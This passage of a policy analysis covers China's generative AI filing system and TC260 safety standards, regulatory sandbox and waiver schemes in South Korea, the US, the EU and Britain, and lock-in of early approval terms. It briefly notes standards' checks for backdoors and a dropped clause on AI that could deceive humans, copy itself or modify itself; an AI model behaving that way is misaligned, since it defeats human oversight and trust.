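The first written criteria came from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. It published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) on 11 October, six weeks after the first approvals, and the consultation closed two weeks later, according to Digital Policy Alert. In the final version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003, the committee told companies to assess themselves against the requirements when they filed.

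A technical document of this kind ranks below a national standard. In May 2024 the authorities published a draft standard based on it, this time with about two months for comments. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the final text, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. The standard is recommended, not legally binding, but according to its introduction it supports filing and registration, so a company that wants approval has good reason to treat it as binding.

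Both documents use the same list of 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of the state, terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. The others are discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of people's rights (including harm to their health or privacy), and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The table compares the main tests.

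| Test | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data checked by hand | At least 4,000 items in total; 96% must be free of the risks | At least 4,000 items for each medium (text, images, audio, video); 96% | Larger sample for models with several media |
| Training data checked by software | At least 10% of the total; 98% | At least 10% for each medium; 98% | Applied to each medium |
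| Size of the main question bank | 2,000 | 2,000, covering every medium and language offered | Wider coverage |
| Safe answers | 90% in three tests of at least 1,000 questions: by hand, by keyword and by classifier | 90% in two tests of at least 1,000 questions: by hand and by software | Two software tests merged |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused, from a sample of 300 | Same | None in the rates; every medium and language covered |
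| Questions the model should answer | At most 5% refused, from a sample of 300 | Same | None in the rates; every medium and language covered |

The 2025 standard hardly changed the numbers, but it changed the status of some of them. The 90 percent requirement is in the main text, while the other figures in the table have moved to an annex of reference methods. The standard also added checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and rules for models that run on a user's device. It dropped requirements on chip supply and a clause requiring anyone building on another company's foundation model to use one already filed with the authorities.

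The test questions give some risks much more weight than others. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, "core values" and discrimination, needs at least 50 questions in the main bank, while each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the first two groups account for 850 of them, or three-quarters. Harm to someone's physical or mental health needs only 20 questions. In a bank of 2,000, a model could get all 20 wrong and still score 99 percent.

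A model can't pass by avoiding all political questions, because those it should answer include some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. But the tests are simple questions and answers. According to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explanation of the 2024 draft, the tests do not require attempts to trick the model into a forbidden answer.

### Did the early reviews shape the criteria?

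The order of events is consistent with the approvals having shaped TC260-003, and the list of drafters is further evidence. Six of the first eight approved organisations helped draft it: Baidu, Baichuan, SenseTime, Zhipu AI, the Shanghai laboratory and MiniMax, which is listed under its company name. They had just been through the review and knew what officials had asked. State bodies also took part, including the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

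However, the committee had probably begun work before the eight approvals, since six weeks is a short time to turn them into such a detailed document. The reviews and the draft also shared older sources. TC260-003 defines "illegal and unhealthy" information by reference to an earlier regulation on online content, and the CAC had required security assessments of news services since 2017. Any Chinese standard would have included the ban on inciting subversion, whatever officials learned from Ernie Bot.

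A match in specific numbers, such as the sample of 4,000 items, would be better evidence. But public sources don't answer even the first question of the four-part test, which is whether the condition appeared in the first approval. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that companies' security self-assessments were already unavailable to the public under the 2022 algorithm registry. Experience from the reviews probably reached the drafters, but no public document shows which terms came from it.

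Later practice seems to have had little effect on the numbers in the written standard. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, said provincial offices often demanded higher scores than the written ones. It recommended a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97 percent, according to Bit Wise. NetEase benefits if companies think the process is hard, but the interviews also describe official tests that go beyond the paperwork. The 2025 standard kept the figures at 2,000 questions and a 95 percent refusal rate, so it seems to set a minimum that officials can raise without explaining why.

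### More than a thousand services

The system has grown quickly. By August 2024, 190 models had completed the filing. The total reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest count is 1,245 services as of 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's 20 November announcement, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

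Another 955 applications had gone through a simpler local registration, which is open to products that directly call a model already on the list, so one approval can support many products. The same announcement records 133 new filings in September and October but only one change to an existing filing. Companies update their models far more often than that, so most updates probably do not lead to a new entry. Under the October 2023 draft, companies were to file again after important updates, but TC260-003 called only for a new in-house assessment. An approval is therefore less likely to freeze a model, as Upstart's no-action letter might have, but the public list then provides little information about the version people are using.

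The filing is a real expense for a small company. A ChinaTalk writer posing as a student founder received quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) for help with the paperwork, according to *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. Reviews typically took two to five months. In February 2026, Beijing officials reported that one-to-one guidance had cut the city's average to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

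New rules in 2026 added to the system without replacing it. In April the CAC and four other departments issued interim measures on services that imitate human interaction, such as AI companions. The measures require security management from deployment to shutdown and bar providers from sharing users' conversations with third parties (GMT8 Press, *State Internet Information Office and four other departments*, 2026). One such service was among the September and October filings under the 2023 measures.

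In January, TC260 also circulated draft guidance for AI applications in general, *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026). The drafters include two large banks and a statistics centre of the national health authority. The first three people listed as drafters are also the first three listed for the 2025 standard.

### Quick learning or entrenched content control

The argument that China learned quickly rests largely on speed. TC260-003 appeared six months after the first approvals, whereas the FAA took two years after its 2023 drone exemptions to issue even a proposal. Officials also tried the products themselves instead of relying on what companies told them. The committee then revised its October draft, which had demanded error-free answers, a standard no chatbot could meet. The final version asked for technical measures to reduce errors.

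That change was sensible, but it could have come from companies' complaints as easily as from test results. The required pass and refusal rates are a better sign of whether anyone learned from the reviews. About 300 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, yet the 2025 standard kept every rate the same. Because the decisions aren't published, outsiders can't tell whether the first guesses were right or nobody used the results to check them.

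The opposing claim is that the approvals entrenched content control as the meaning of AI safety. Chinese internet law already prioritized content control long before the approvals, and the Interim Measures themselves are particularly concerned with information content, as Zou and Zhang observe. But the approvals gave companies a practical reason to build around that priority. Companies now maintain keyword lists and question banks, and vendors sell help with both. Many local governments also require a completed filing for subsidies, according to ChinaTalk. This would make a different definition of safety more expensive to adopt.

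A paragraph that the committee added to TC260-003 after the October draft supports this view. In it, the committee told providers to watch for long-term risks, including AI that could deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and for AI that could help with malware or with biological and chemical weapons. The committee provided no test, threshold or question bank for these risks. The May 2024 draft of the national standard left the paragraph out, and the requirements in the final standard do not restore it. ChinaTalk found that the CAC rarely emphasises such dangers, and that officials have responded little to weak results on them from leading Chinese companies.

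Chinese work on AI safety also extends beyond content control. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a separate, voluntary programme that tests coding models and automated agents. Zhipu AI has said it uses NetEase's services to check for dangerous capabilities before release. Companies can skip both kinds of testing, but they must satisfy the CAC about content before they can lawfully launch a chatbot to the public.

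The CAC could use its access to unreleased models to test for other dangers, and Bit Wise suggests that a licensing system might become a strong tool for governing them. The CAC would need new tests, because a keyword list is of little use against an agent that makes payments or operates other software. ChinaTalk expects the CAC to respond to agents by tightening companies' liability and leaving them to solve the technical problem.

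## General waiver schemes for AI

Zoox and Tesla sought relief under laws written for one industry. Several governments have set up or proposed broader schemes, in which companies in many industries can ask for relief from any rule that hinders them. South Korea has run such a scheme since 2019. The European Union requires its member states to open sandboxes for AI, while the American and British schemes are still proposals.

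| | South Korea | US SANDBOX Act (bill) | EU AI Act | UK AI Growth Lab (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Ministries | The agency in charge of the rule, then the White House science office on appeal | National authorities | Central government or regulators |
| What it relaxes | Laws and rules that block a new product | Federal regulations and guidance, but not statutes | Mainly fines and limits on reusing personal data | Selected rules, with some protections off limits |
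| How long | Two years, plus two or more | Two years, renewable up to ten | As long as the project needs | A limited period, not yet fixed |
| If the authority is silent | After 30 days, the company can assume it needs no permit | After 90 days, or 120 with an extension, the agency counts as not objecting | No automatic approval | Not settled |
| Route to the general rules | Ministries amend the law if the trial goes well | Yearly list for Congress, with a fast-track vote | Yearly reports with recommendations | Possible power to make changes permanent |

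### South Korea's record

Korean ministries grant two main kinds of permit. A temporary approval lets a company sell a product that existing rules do not properly cover. A demonstration exemption lets it test, within set limits, a product that a rule forbids. The 30-day limit in the table applies to an earlier step, in which a company asks whether it needs a permit.

Separate programmes cover information technology, manufacturing, finance, smart cities and special zones. Smart City Korea's *3 years of regulatory sandbox implementation, publication of regulatory sandbox white paper* lists delivery robots, mobile driving licences, loan comparison services and shared kitchens among the approved projects.

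The scheme is large and old enough to show roughly how often individual permission leads to a change in the rules. By April 2020, 15 months after the start, the government had approved 227 projects. It had finished changing the rules for nine of them, or 4 percent, as Kwangho Lee reported in *Acceleration of 'Regulatory Sandbox' Legal Revisions... 9 Completed, 64 in Preparation*. It had partly changed them for another 18 and was preparing legislation for 64. By July 2024 there had been 1,266 approvals and 308 regulatory improvements, a ratio of 24 percent, according to Asia Economy's *Operation of Private Mediation Body to Resolve Regulatory Sandbox 'Delays in Review'*.

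The 24 percent figure probably understates the long-run rate, because many approvals were recent and their trials had not finished. The government had approved 632 projects by January 2022. If all 308 improvements concerned those older projects, the rate would be 49 percent. Perhaps between a quarter and a half of approvals lead to a change within a few years.

Even this range is hard to interpret. The 2020 figures count projects, so one amendment that helps 20 shared kitchens would count 20 times. If the 2024 figure also counts projects, the number of rules changed is much smaller than 308. Ministries may also prefer to approve projects whose rules they already plan to change, in which case that plan would lead to both the approval and the amendment. The totals also don't show whether the new rules kept the conditions of the trials.

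Token securities, which are investments recorded on a distributed ledger, are one clear case of a move from sandbox to general law. Choi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fintech 2026* that companies could once issue them only through the sandbox. Amendments to two securities laws now let companies issue them under the ordinary regime.

The government tends to cite economic results. Asia Economy's *Regulatory Sandbox Approvals Surpass 1,000 Cases... Attracting 18 Trillion Won in Investment* reports 18 trillion won (roughly $14 billion) in investment and about 14,000 new jobs by July 2023. These figures are no better evidence of safety than the fundraising of companies in the British financial sandbox.

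Japan shows that the number of approvals depends heavily on how a country designs its scheme. By March 2026 Japan's economy ministry had approved only 21 sandbox projects, none in the previous 12 months. Under a separate procedure, it had given 302 answers to companies asking whether a rule applied to their plans, which suggests that many companies may need the law explained more than they need an exemption.

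### Permits that outlast their term

A Korean permit normally lasts two years and can be extended once for two more. Four years is often too short to change a law, so the government had to decide what happens to a company whose permit expires before the law changes.

In January 2020, the government planned to extend temporary approvals automatically until the legislature acted, Asia Economy reported. It would treat demonstration exemptions more cautiously. A company that had proved its product safe could convert its exemption into a temporary approval or apply for another extension. The government later added a procedure for companies to request a change in the law.

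Automatic extension is fair to a company that has met every requirement, and shutting down a safe delivery service because a parliamentary committee had not had time to act would be wasteful. But automatic extension also removes a deadline that might have prompted the committee to act. The company continues under conditions that officials wrote for a trial, while a competitor still needs its own permit.

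Companies seem dissatisfied with this arrangement. Lee Mi-na (2026), a reporter for E-Daily, describes businesses that finish their trials but must keep operating under "temporary status" because the law has not changed. Applications to the information technology sandbox fell from 110 in 2024 to 67 in 2025, and to 33 in the first seven months of 2026. Slow coordination between ministries is another complaint, so delays in amending the law may explain only part of the fall.

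The government has responded mostly by improving the permits. Asia Economy's *Regulatory Sandbox Accelerated and Startup Criteria Eased* (2025) describes shorter reviews and longer permit validity from 2026. In June 2026, the ministry for small businesses restricted permit conditions unrelated to a company's core business, as Boo (2026) reported in *South Korea clarifies conditions on regulatory sandbox exemptions*. This should leave officials with fewer irrelevant conditions to copy into later permits. The financial regulator has promised more help for companies after they leave its sandbox, according to the Financial Services Commission's *FSC Chairman holds meeting to seek ways to upgrade financial regulatory sandbox* (2026).

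A bill for new regional industrial zones would go much further. Kim (2026), in *초광역특구에 규제특례 320개…로봇·자율차·바이오 규제 푼다*, reports that local governments and companies could choose from about 320 listed exemptions. They could also ask for a rule not covered by the list to be temporarily suspended. A committee on regulation would review the requests, and the prime minister would have to approve each zone. The official in charge could not say how many of the exemptions were new, because the government had not counted how many overlapped with those in existing zones.

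An exemption on a preset list is already close to a general rule, because it applies to anyone who qualifies in a given place and nobody has to argue for it again.

### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would put the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in charge of a programme of temporary waivers for AI.

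The bill covers almost any federal regulation, along with related guidance, even if Congress expressly ordered the agency to write it. It does not cover statutes, state laws or consumers' existing rights to sue, according to *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026). For example, the US Chamber of Commerce wants to relax the rule that lenders must explain why they refused someone credit, which is difficult for a lender whose AI model is hard to interpret. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires this explanation, so waiving the regulation alone might not help.

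The vehicle standard that requires a brake pedal, by contrast, is a regulation, so a company like Zoox could apparently seek relief from it under the bill without passing an equivalence test.

According to the text in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), a database copy of the bill, the procedure would work as follows:

1. The company identifies the rules it wants waived, describes the foreseeable risks and explains how the benefits outweigh them.
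2. OSTP passes the application within 14 days to each agency responsible for one of the rules.
3. The agency has 90 days to decide, and may ask for 30 more. It must give written reasons.
4. If the agency refuses, the company can appeal to OSTP's director, who can overrule it.
5. The company signs an agreement that lists the waived rules and the safeguards it must follow.

A waiver lasts two years. The company can renew it four times, for a total of ten years, and the director must agree to each renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken its agreement. The programme would end after 12 years.

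The public could comment on the criteria for reviewing applications, but not on individual applications. Agencies would have to seek input from "the private sector and technical experts". Companies would have to report harm to consumers within 72 hours.

The bill defines the relevant risks rather narrowly. A "health and safety risk" is one that is "likely to cause" injury, death or a substantial effect on someone's health. Read literally, this definition excludes a small chance of a very large disaster. A "risk of economic damage" must involve tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. A bad loan would not obviously qualify, though an agency might still object to it as an unfair or deceptive practice.

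### When an agency does not answer

If an agency misses the 90-day deadline, the director "shall presume" that it does not object and "may proceed with the application". The waiver still takes effect only once the company has signed an agreement with the director and the head of the agency, although critics sometimes describe the 90-day limit as automatic approval. The bill does not specify what happens if an agency that missed the deadline also fails to sign.

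Silence would cause a more practical problem for the safeguards, because the agency would produce no written decision. The agreement has to reduce the risks described in that decision, and the company has to warn consumers of the same risks. The director could presumably add safeguards anyway, but without the list of risks on which the bill bases them.

Overworked agencies are the most likely to miss deadlines, and new and difficult applications take the longest to assess. The presumption would therefore tend to favour applicants in the cases that most need study. Some deadline is still reasonable, since General Motors waited more than two years for a decision on the Cruise Origin and never got one. The scheme could instead require the agency to explain any missed deadline to Congress, which would put pressure on the agency without presuming an answer.

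### From waivers to repeal

OSTP's director could also apply for a waiver that no company had requested. If the agency agreed, any company could apply to use that waiver by accepting an agreement. If the agency refused, the director could appeal and would also decide the appeal. Kraus calls the need for agency approval a "quite surmountable" obstacle. Under this procedure, the White House could largely suspend a regulation for AI companies without the public rulemaking that an agency normally needs to repeal one.

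The bill would also create a direct way to turn waivers into permanent regulatory changes. Every year, after 1 May, the director would send Congress a "special message" listing regulations that should be amended or repealed because companies had operated safely without them. Congress could adopt the changes by simple majorities in both chambers, with two hours of House debate on each resolution and no filibuster in the Senate. Kraus points out that the existing Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel recent rules, while the SANDBOX Act would cover older ones and allow precise amendments.

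This would be a stronger link than Article 40 in the EU's vehicle law in that Congress could complete the process within months, but a weaker one in that Congress is not required to act.

Congress would receive more evidence for changing rules than for keeping them. The director must report how often each rule has been waived and explain why the waived rules should be amended or repealed. As drafted, the same duty covers rules for which agencies have refused a waiver. If an agency turned down ten applications because a rule prevented injuries, the director would still have to explain why the rule should change. No one is required to list the rules that the trials showed to be worth keeping. Members of Congress could also read separate annual reports, which would describe harm to the public.

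The number of waivers is poor evidence of whether a rule was needed, which only the results of the companies that received them can show. If 30 companies receive a waiver because the first one did, that shows demand for relief.

### The argument over the bill

Supporters emphasise predictability. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* says the bill would let developers experiment "while still preserving accountability", and points to Utah's earlier sandboxes. The committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz's AI Policy Framework* reports that the chip designer Arm welcomed a transparent waiver process. *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, stresses that OSTP would have to evaluate the waivers and report to Congress.

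There is a reasonable case that many rules fit AI badly. Transport regulations often assume a human operator, and one trade group wants generative AI kept outside 2011 guidance on banks' models. Kraus accepts this but objects that self-driving cars arguably need new standards, "not no standards". The bill would allow Congress to adapt or repeal a rule, but does nothing to favour adapting it.

Much of the criticism concerns who would hold the power. Goodwin, policy director of the Center for Progressive Reform, argues in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* that OSTP could grant individual businesses nearly limitless exemptions with little oversight. "Nearly limitless" overstates a power that does not extend to statutes. But the worry about favouritism has some basis, since the bill's four stated purposes all concern developing AI, creating jobs and expanding economic opportunity, and an office with those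 aims would hear appeals from agencies whose job is safety.

Other opponents focus on the people who would use the products. Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained that the bill "treats Americans as test subjects", according to Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025). A letter published by the WGA, the screenwriters' union, argued that ten years is far longer than anyone needs to pilot a product. This is hard to dispute for software that changes every few months, and a waiver that lasts ten years is a long-term business arrangement.

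Dozens of public interest groups signed the Center for Progressive Reform's *Joint Letter to Congress Opposing the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750)* in December 2025. In *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (September 2026), the Center for American Progress called the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad deregulation.

The bill has made little progress. PolicySoup's *SANDBOX Act*, a bill tracker, showed it in June 2026 still before the committee that Cruz chairs.

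A similar proposal for finance has come closer to a vote. The CLARITY Act, a cryptocurrency bill, would create "AI Innovation Labs" in which financial firms could test AI. In Americans for Financial Reform's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox in Crypto Bill* (2026), 78 organisations warned that almost any company using AI could request full waivers of civil rights and investor protection laws. If they are right, the bill goes further than the SANDBOX Act, which would not allow waivers of statutes. The Senate failed to advance the CLARITY Act on 15 September, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). It was still pending in October after a 49–50 procedural vote, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026).

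### The EU AI Act's sandboxes

The EU's sandboxes relax the rules much less. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, a company develops and tests an AI system under a plan agreed with a national authority. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities cannot fine it for breaking the Act during the trial, but it remains liable for any damage it causes. Article 58 covers how the sandboxes operate, including a three-month limit for answering applications.

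Article 59 is the closest provision to a waiver. It lets a participant reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the system serves a substantial public interest, such as health or transport safety. The participant must show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be adequate, keep the personal data in a separate environment, and delete it afterwards.

At the end of a trial, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and the results. Under *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* (ai-act-law.eu), these reports should speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". Conformity assessment is the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Other authorities and the private bodies that carry out some of these checks must take the reports "positively into account".

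An exit report has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. An exit report creates no such presumption. If a company left a Spanish sandbox with a good report on its recruitment software, a German authority could still find that the software breaks the law, as long as it had considered the report.

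The reports may nevertheless have more influence than the drafters intended, because the standards are late. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. Until a standard gives one, an exit report that records an accepted error rate could be one of the few official indications of what "appropriate" means. Later applicants would have good reason to ask for the same treatment.

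Most people might never see the report, because the authority can publish it only if the company explicitly agrees. Even the Commission and the European AI Board, which represents the member states, need the company's agreement to read it. Upstart's testing plan was confidential in the same way. But the authorities must also send annual reports with lessons and recommendations, including on possible changes to the Act, so some of what they learn should reach the people who revise the rules.

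The Act originally required each member state to have a working sandbox by 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's note, 2026). It also postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

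The new dates leave very little time for learning. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and takes three months to accept an applicant, the company will start its trial one month before the obligations for recruitment software apply. The exit report will come too late to help the company prepare for them.

Few countries seem likely to have a working sandbox early. In July 2026, Shaping Tomorrow's forecasting brief *The Empty Sandbox* still treated working sandboxes outside Spain as a future development. New provisions on sandbox access and on testing in real-world conditions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The law firm CMS describes a further sandbox at EU level, which the Commission's AI Office is to run from 2028.

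### Britain's AI Growth Lab

The UK government proposed an AI Growth Lab in October 2025 and took evidence on it until January 2026. Unlike the Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox, it would work across the economy, with health care, professional services, transport and robotics among the first candidates. It could also switch off or modify legal requirements that no single regulator can waive, so it would need new legislation.

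The government proposed that either a central body could oversee every pilot or a lead regulator could take charge of each one. A central body could more easily handle a product that falls under several regulators, such as a delivery robot that films the street, while a sector's own regulator would know more about the particular dangers. The government also suggested that some protections should not be waived, including consumer rights, workers' protections and fundamental rights.

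The most important idea for rulemaking is a streamlined power to make a successful pilot's changes permanent. British ministers usually make such changes by statutory instrument, which is secondary legislation that Parliament can approve or reject but, with rare exceptions, cannot amend. If an instrument copied the pilot's terms, members of Parliament could not keep the exemption while tightening one of its conditions. They would have to accept all the terms or reject a pilot that companies and customers already relied on.

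In Korea, companies wait in temporary status for a law to change. A permanent power would spare British companies that wait, but it would depend on a sound definition of "successful", settled before the pilot starts. In a pilot as small as Zoox's first fleet, the absence of accidents would not be enough to show success.

### The most capable general models

These schemes can only relax rules that already exist. Developers of the most capable general models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, face few binding rules before release. China requires a filing for public chatbots. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to get official approval before releasing them. No American federal law requires a general model to pass a safety test first.

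The United States relies partly on negotiated commitments. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

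The accord resembles a waiver in that a few companies settle terms with the executive before a general rule exists. But a waiver gives the company something it could not otherwise have, and the government can take it back. If Zoox breaks its conditions, NHTSA can suspend the exemption, and the cars have to stop carrying passengers. A company that breaks the accord by failing to hire an auditor can still lawfully release its next model, because there is no underlying ban to come back into force. The government might embarrass the company or withhold contracts, and a false public promise could bring a claim for deception.

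The accord also cannot include an equivalence test, because the six companies are committing to standards that nobody has published yet. Their auditors are due a month before the standards, so the auditors will probably start from the companies' own procedures. If the minimum standards resemble those procedures, it will be hard to tell whether the government judged the procedures adequate or had nothing else to work from.

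Congress might later pass binding rules. A draft by Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework in October, which includes a role for federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The accord's standards would be an obvious starting point for either proposal, since the largest companies would already be following them.

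If Congress passed both the Senate draft and the SANDBOX Act, developers of these models could also seek real waivers. A developer could ask to skip a testing requirement that an agency had written to carry out the statute, but not the duty of care, because that would be in the statute itself. The agency would have 90 days to answer, and would have to argue that a rare but catastrophic failure counts as "likely".

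## Ways to stop early approvals from fixing the rules

Most of the approvals in the earlier sections had an end date, and regulators could usually revoke them early. Little in the law prevented regulators from changing the terms, but the original terms often last anyway. This happens for several reasons, and a safeguard that addresses one of these reasons may do nothing about the others.

### Why first terms last

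Companies spend money to meet the terms of an early approval. A drone operator that has bought radar to satisfy one condition will resist a new condition that makes the radar useless, even if the new condition is safer. Customers also come to depend on the product, as some European Tesla drivers may already have done.

Regulators have their own reasons to keep the terms of earlier approvals. Copying the last approval is quick, as in Utah's prescribing agreements, and it protects officials from complaints of unequal treatment.

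A regulator also gathers far more data on the design it approved than on the alternatives. Every Zoox robotaxi has a remote assistant on duty, so Zoox's reports can't show how the cars would perform without one. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) add in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* that little research gets done once officials treat a decision as permanent, because agencies and outside funders see little point in studying a settled question.

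### How a worse option can win by coming first

Brian Arthur's 1989 model of competing technologies shows how an early lead can entrench the worse of two options. He had already set it out in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983). Companies choose one after another between technologies A and B. Each technology gives its next user a payoff of *a* + *rn*, where *a* is the payoff to the first user, *n* is the number of earlier users, and *r* is the amount each earlier user adds, for example by exposing faults that the maker then fixes. If *r* is positive, the technology has increasing returns.

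Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* discusses an example from the 1989 version in which the first user gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B becomes better once more than 30 companies have adopted it. The table assumes that each earlier user adds 0.1 to A's payoff and 0.3 to B's, which fits those figures.

| Earlier users of the same technology | Next user's payoff from A | Next user's payoff from B |
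|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first company chooses A because 10 is more than 4. The second compares 10.1 with 4 and also chooses A. After 100 companies have chosen A, the next one compares 20 with 4, although it would have got 34 from B if the first 100 had chosen B. Each company makes the best choice available at the time, but together the first 100 get 1,495 from A and would have got 1,885 from B.

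A government could pay companies to use B until B caught up with A. At the start, this would cost 63, spread over 20 companies. After 100 companies had chosen A, it would cost about 435, spread over 54 companies. A smaller subsidy would have no lasting effect, because companies would return to A as soon as the money ran out.

Arthur also considered companies with different preferences. Suppose half of them value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, the other half value B at 10 and A at 8, and each earlier user of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff. The companies arrive in random order, and which technology wins depends on that order. If A gets more than 20 users ahead, even the companies that prefer B will choose A, and B will gain no more users.

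Approval terms can spread in a similar way. Each approval on the same terms gives the regulator more data and applicants a more reliable template, whether or not the terms were good. The order in which companies apply can therefore affect which terms survive.

### Where the analogy fails

Arthur illustrated his model with an island where drivers have to settle on one side of the road. Once most of them drive on the left, paying a few to switch won't help, but a legislature can move everyone at once. Sweden did this in September 1967, when all its traffic changed from the left to the right on a single morning, though the country had to pay for new signs and buses. In 2026, the CFPB likewise removed the effects test that had been in its credit rules for almost 50 years.

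Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with a bad choice that they could profitably undo. They argue that when something better turns up later, the earlier choice is inefficient only if people could have known better at the time or could still switch at a cost lower than the benefit. By this standard, an agency is not making a mistake if it keeps a clumsy condition because replacing it would cost more than the change is worth.

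They also point out that the owner of the better technology has a reason to rescue it. The owner of B could subsidise its first users and recover the money from later ones. They reject the popular story that VHS was an inferior video format that beat Betamax through luck. VHS tapes recorded for longer, and buyers cared about that.

This defence is less convincing for safety rules. Nobody can own a better set of approval conditions and charge others to use it, so companies have little reason to pay for the experiment. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998), the same economists accept that if past choices can cause inefficiency in markets, the effect would appear larger in law, where precedent has an explicit role.

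### Caps and expiry dates

A cap on an early approval limits how much investment and how many customers come to depend on its terms. An expiry date makes officials review those terms.

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, explains that an expiry date can matter even if the rest of a law is unchanged, because supporters then have to win a vote to keep the law, instead of opponents having to win one to repeal it. An early example is the US Constitution's two-year limit on military funding, which Alexander Hamilton argued would force Congress to reconsider the need for an army and vote on it in public.

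Gersen thinks temporary laws suit newly recognised risks especially well, because legislators deciding whether to renew a law can use information that was not available when they passed it. He also warns that legislators may pass a temporary law more readily than a permanent one, or examine it less closely when they renew it. Kysar (2011) is more sceptical and denies that expiry provisions, which American lawyers call sunset clauses, tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Lawmakers can use new evidence when a law comes up for renewal only if someone has collected it.

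A cap on fleet size can limit what regulators learn, because a fleet as small as Zoox's first provides almost no evidence about deaths. As a compromise, regulators can raise the cap as evidence accumulates. Oye (2016), in *Lessons of the Past*, describes a version for medicines called adaptive licensing. The regulator approves a drug early, but only for patients with a suitable balance of benefit and risk. It then follows patients through registries and electronic health records, and changes the label and licence to reflect the results.

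Neither safeguard helps much if customers would suffer when the permission ended. An exit plan like the one the FCA requires can help, for example by arranging in advance to transfer customers to an ordinary provider. This adds some cost at the start but makes a later refusal more credible.

### Investment and renewal

Companies in the British and Korean sandboxes attracted investment despite the time limits, and Amazon is planning for far more robotaxis than Zoox's two-year exemption covers. These cases do not support a strong version of the common objection to expiry dates, that companies won't invest under a permission that may lapse.

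There is some evidence that end dates deter companies. The EU's temporary regime for distributed ledgers attracted very few operators, although its limits on trading may have deterred companies more than its end date did.

Investors may also fund projects that have only temporary permission because they expect officials to extend it, which would support the opposite objection, that expiry dates mean little. Renewals made up almost half of the waiver requests to the American hazardous materials regulator, and Korea planned to extend some permits automatically. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025), a review of the first decade of sandboxes, describes Doug Sarro's research on Canada, where provincial regulators kept using their sandbox tools to supervise cryptocurrency trading platforms long after the companies had nominally left the sandbox.

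But renewal is not certain. Gersen notes that Congress extended the Bush administration's temporary tax cuts and most of the expiring provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, an anti-terrorism law, but let a ban on certain assault weapons lapse after ten years. The CFPB also let its policies on no-action letters and sandboxes expire in 2022.

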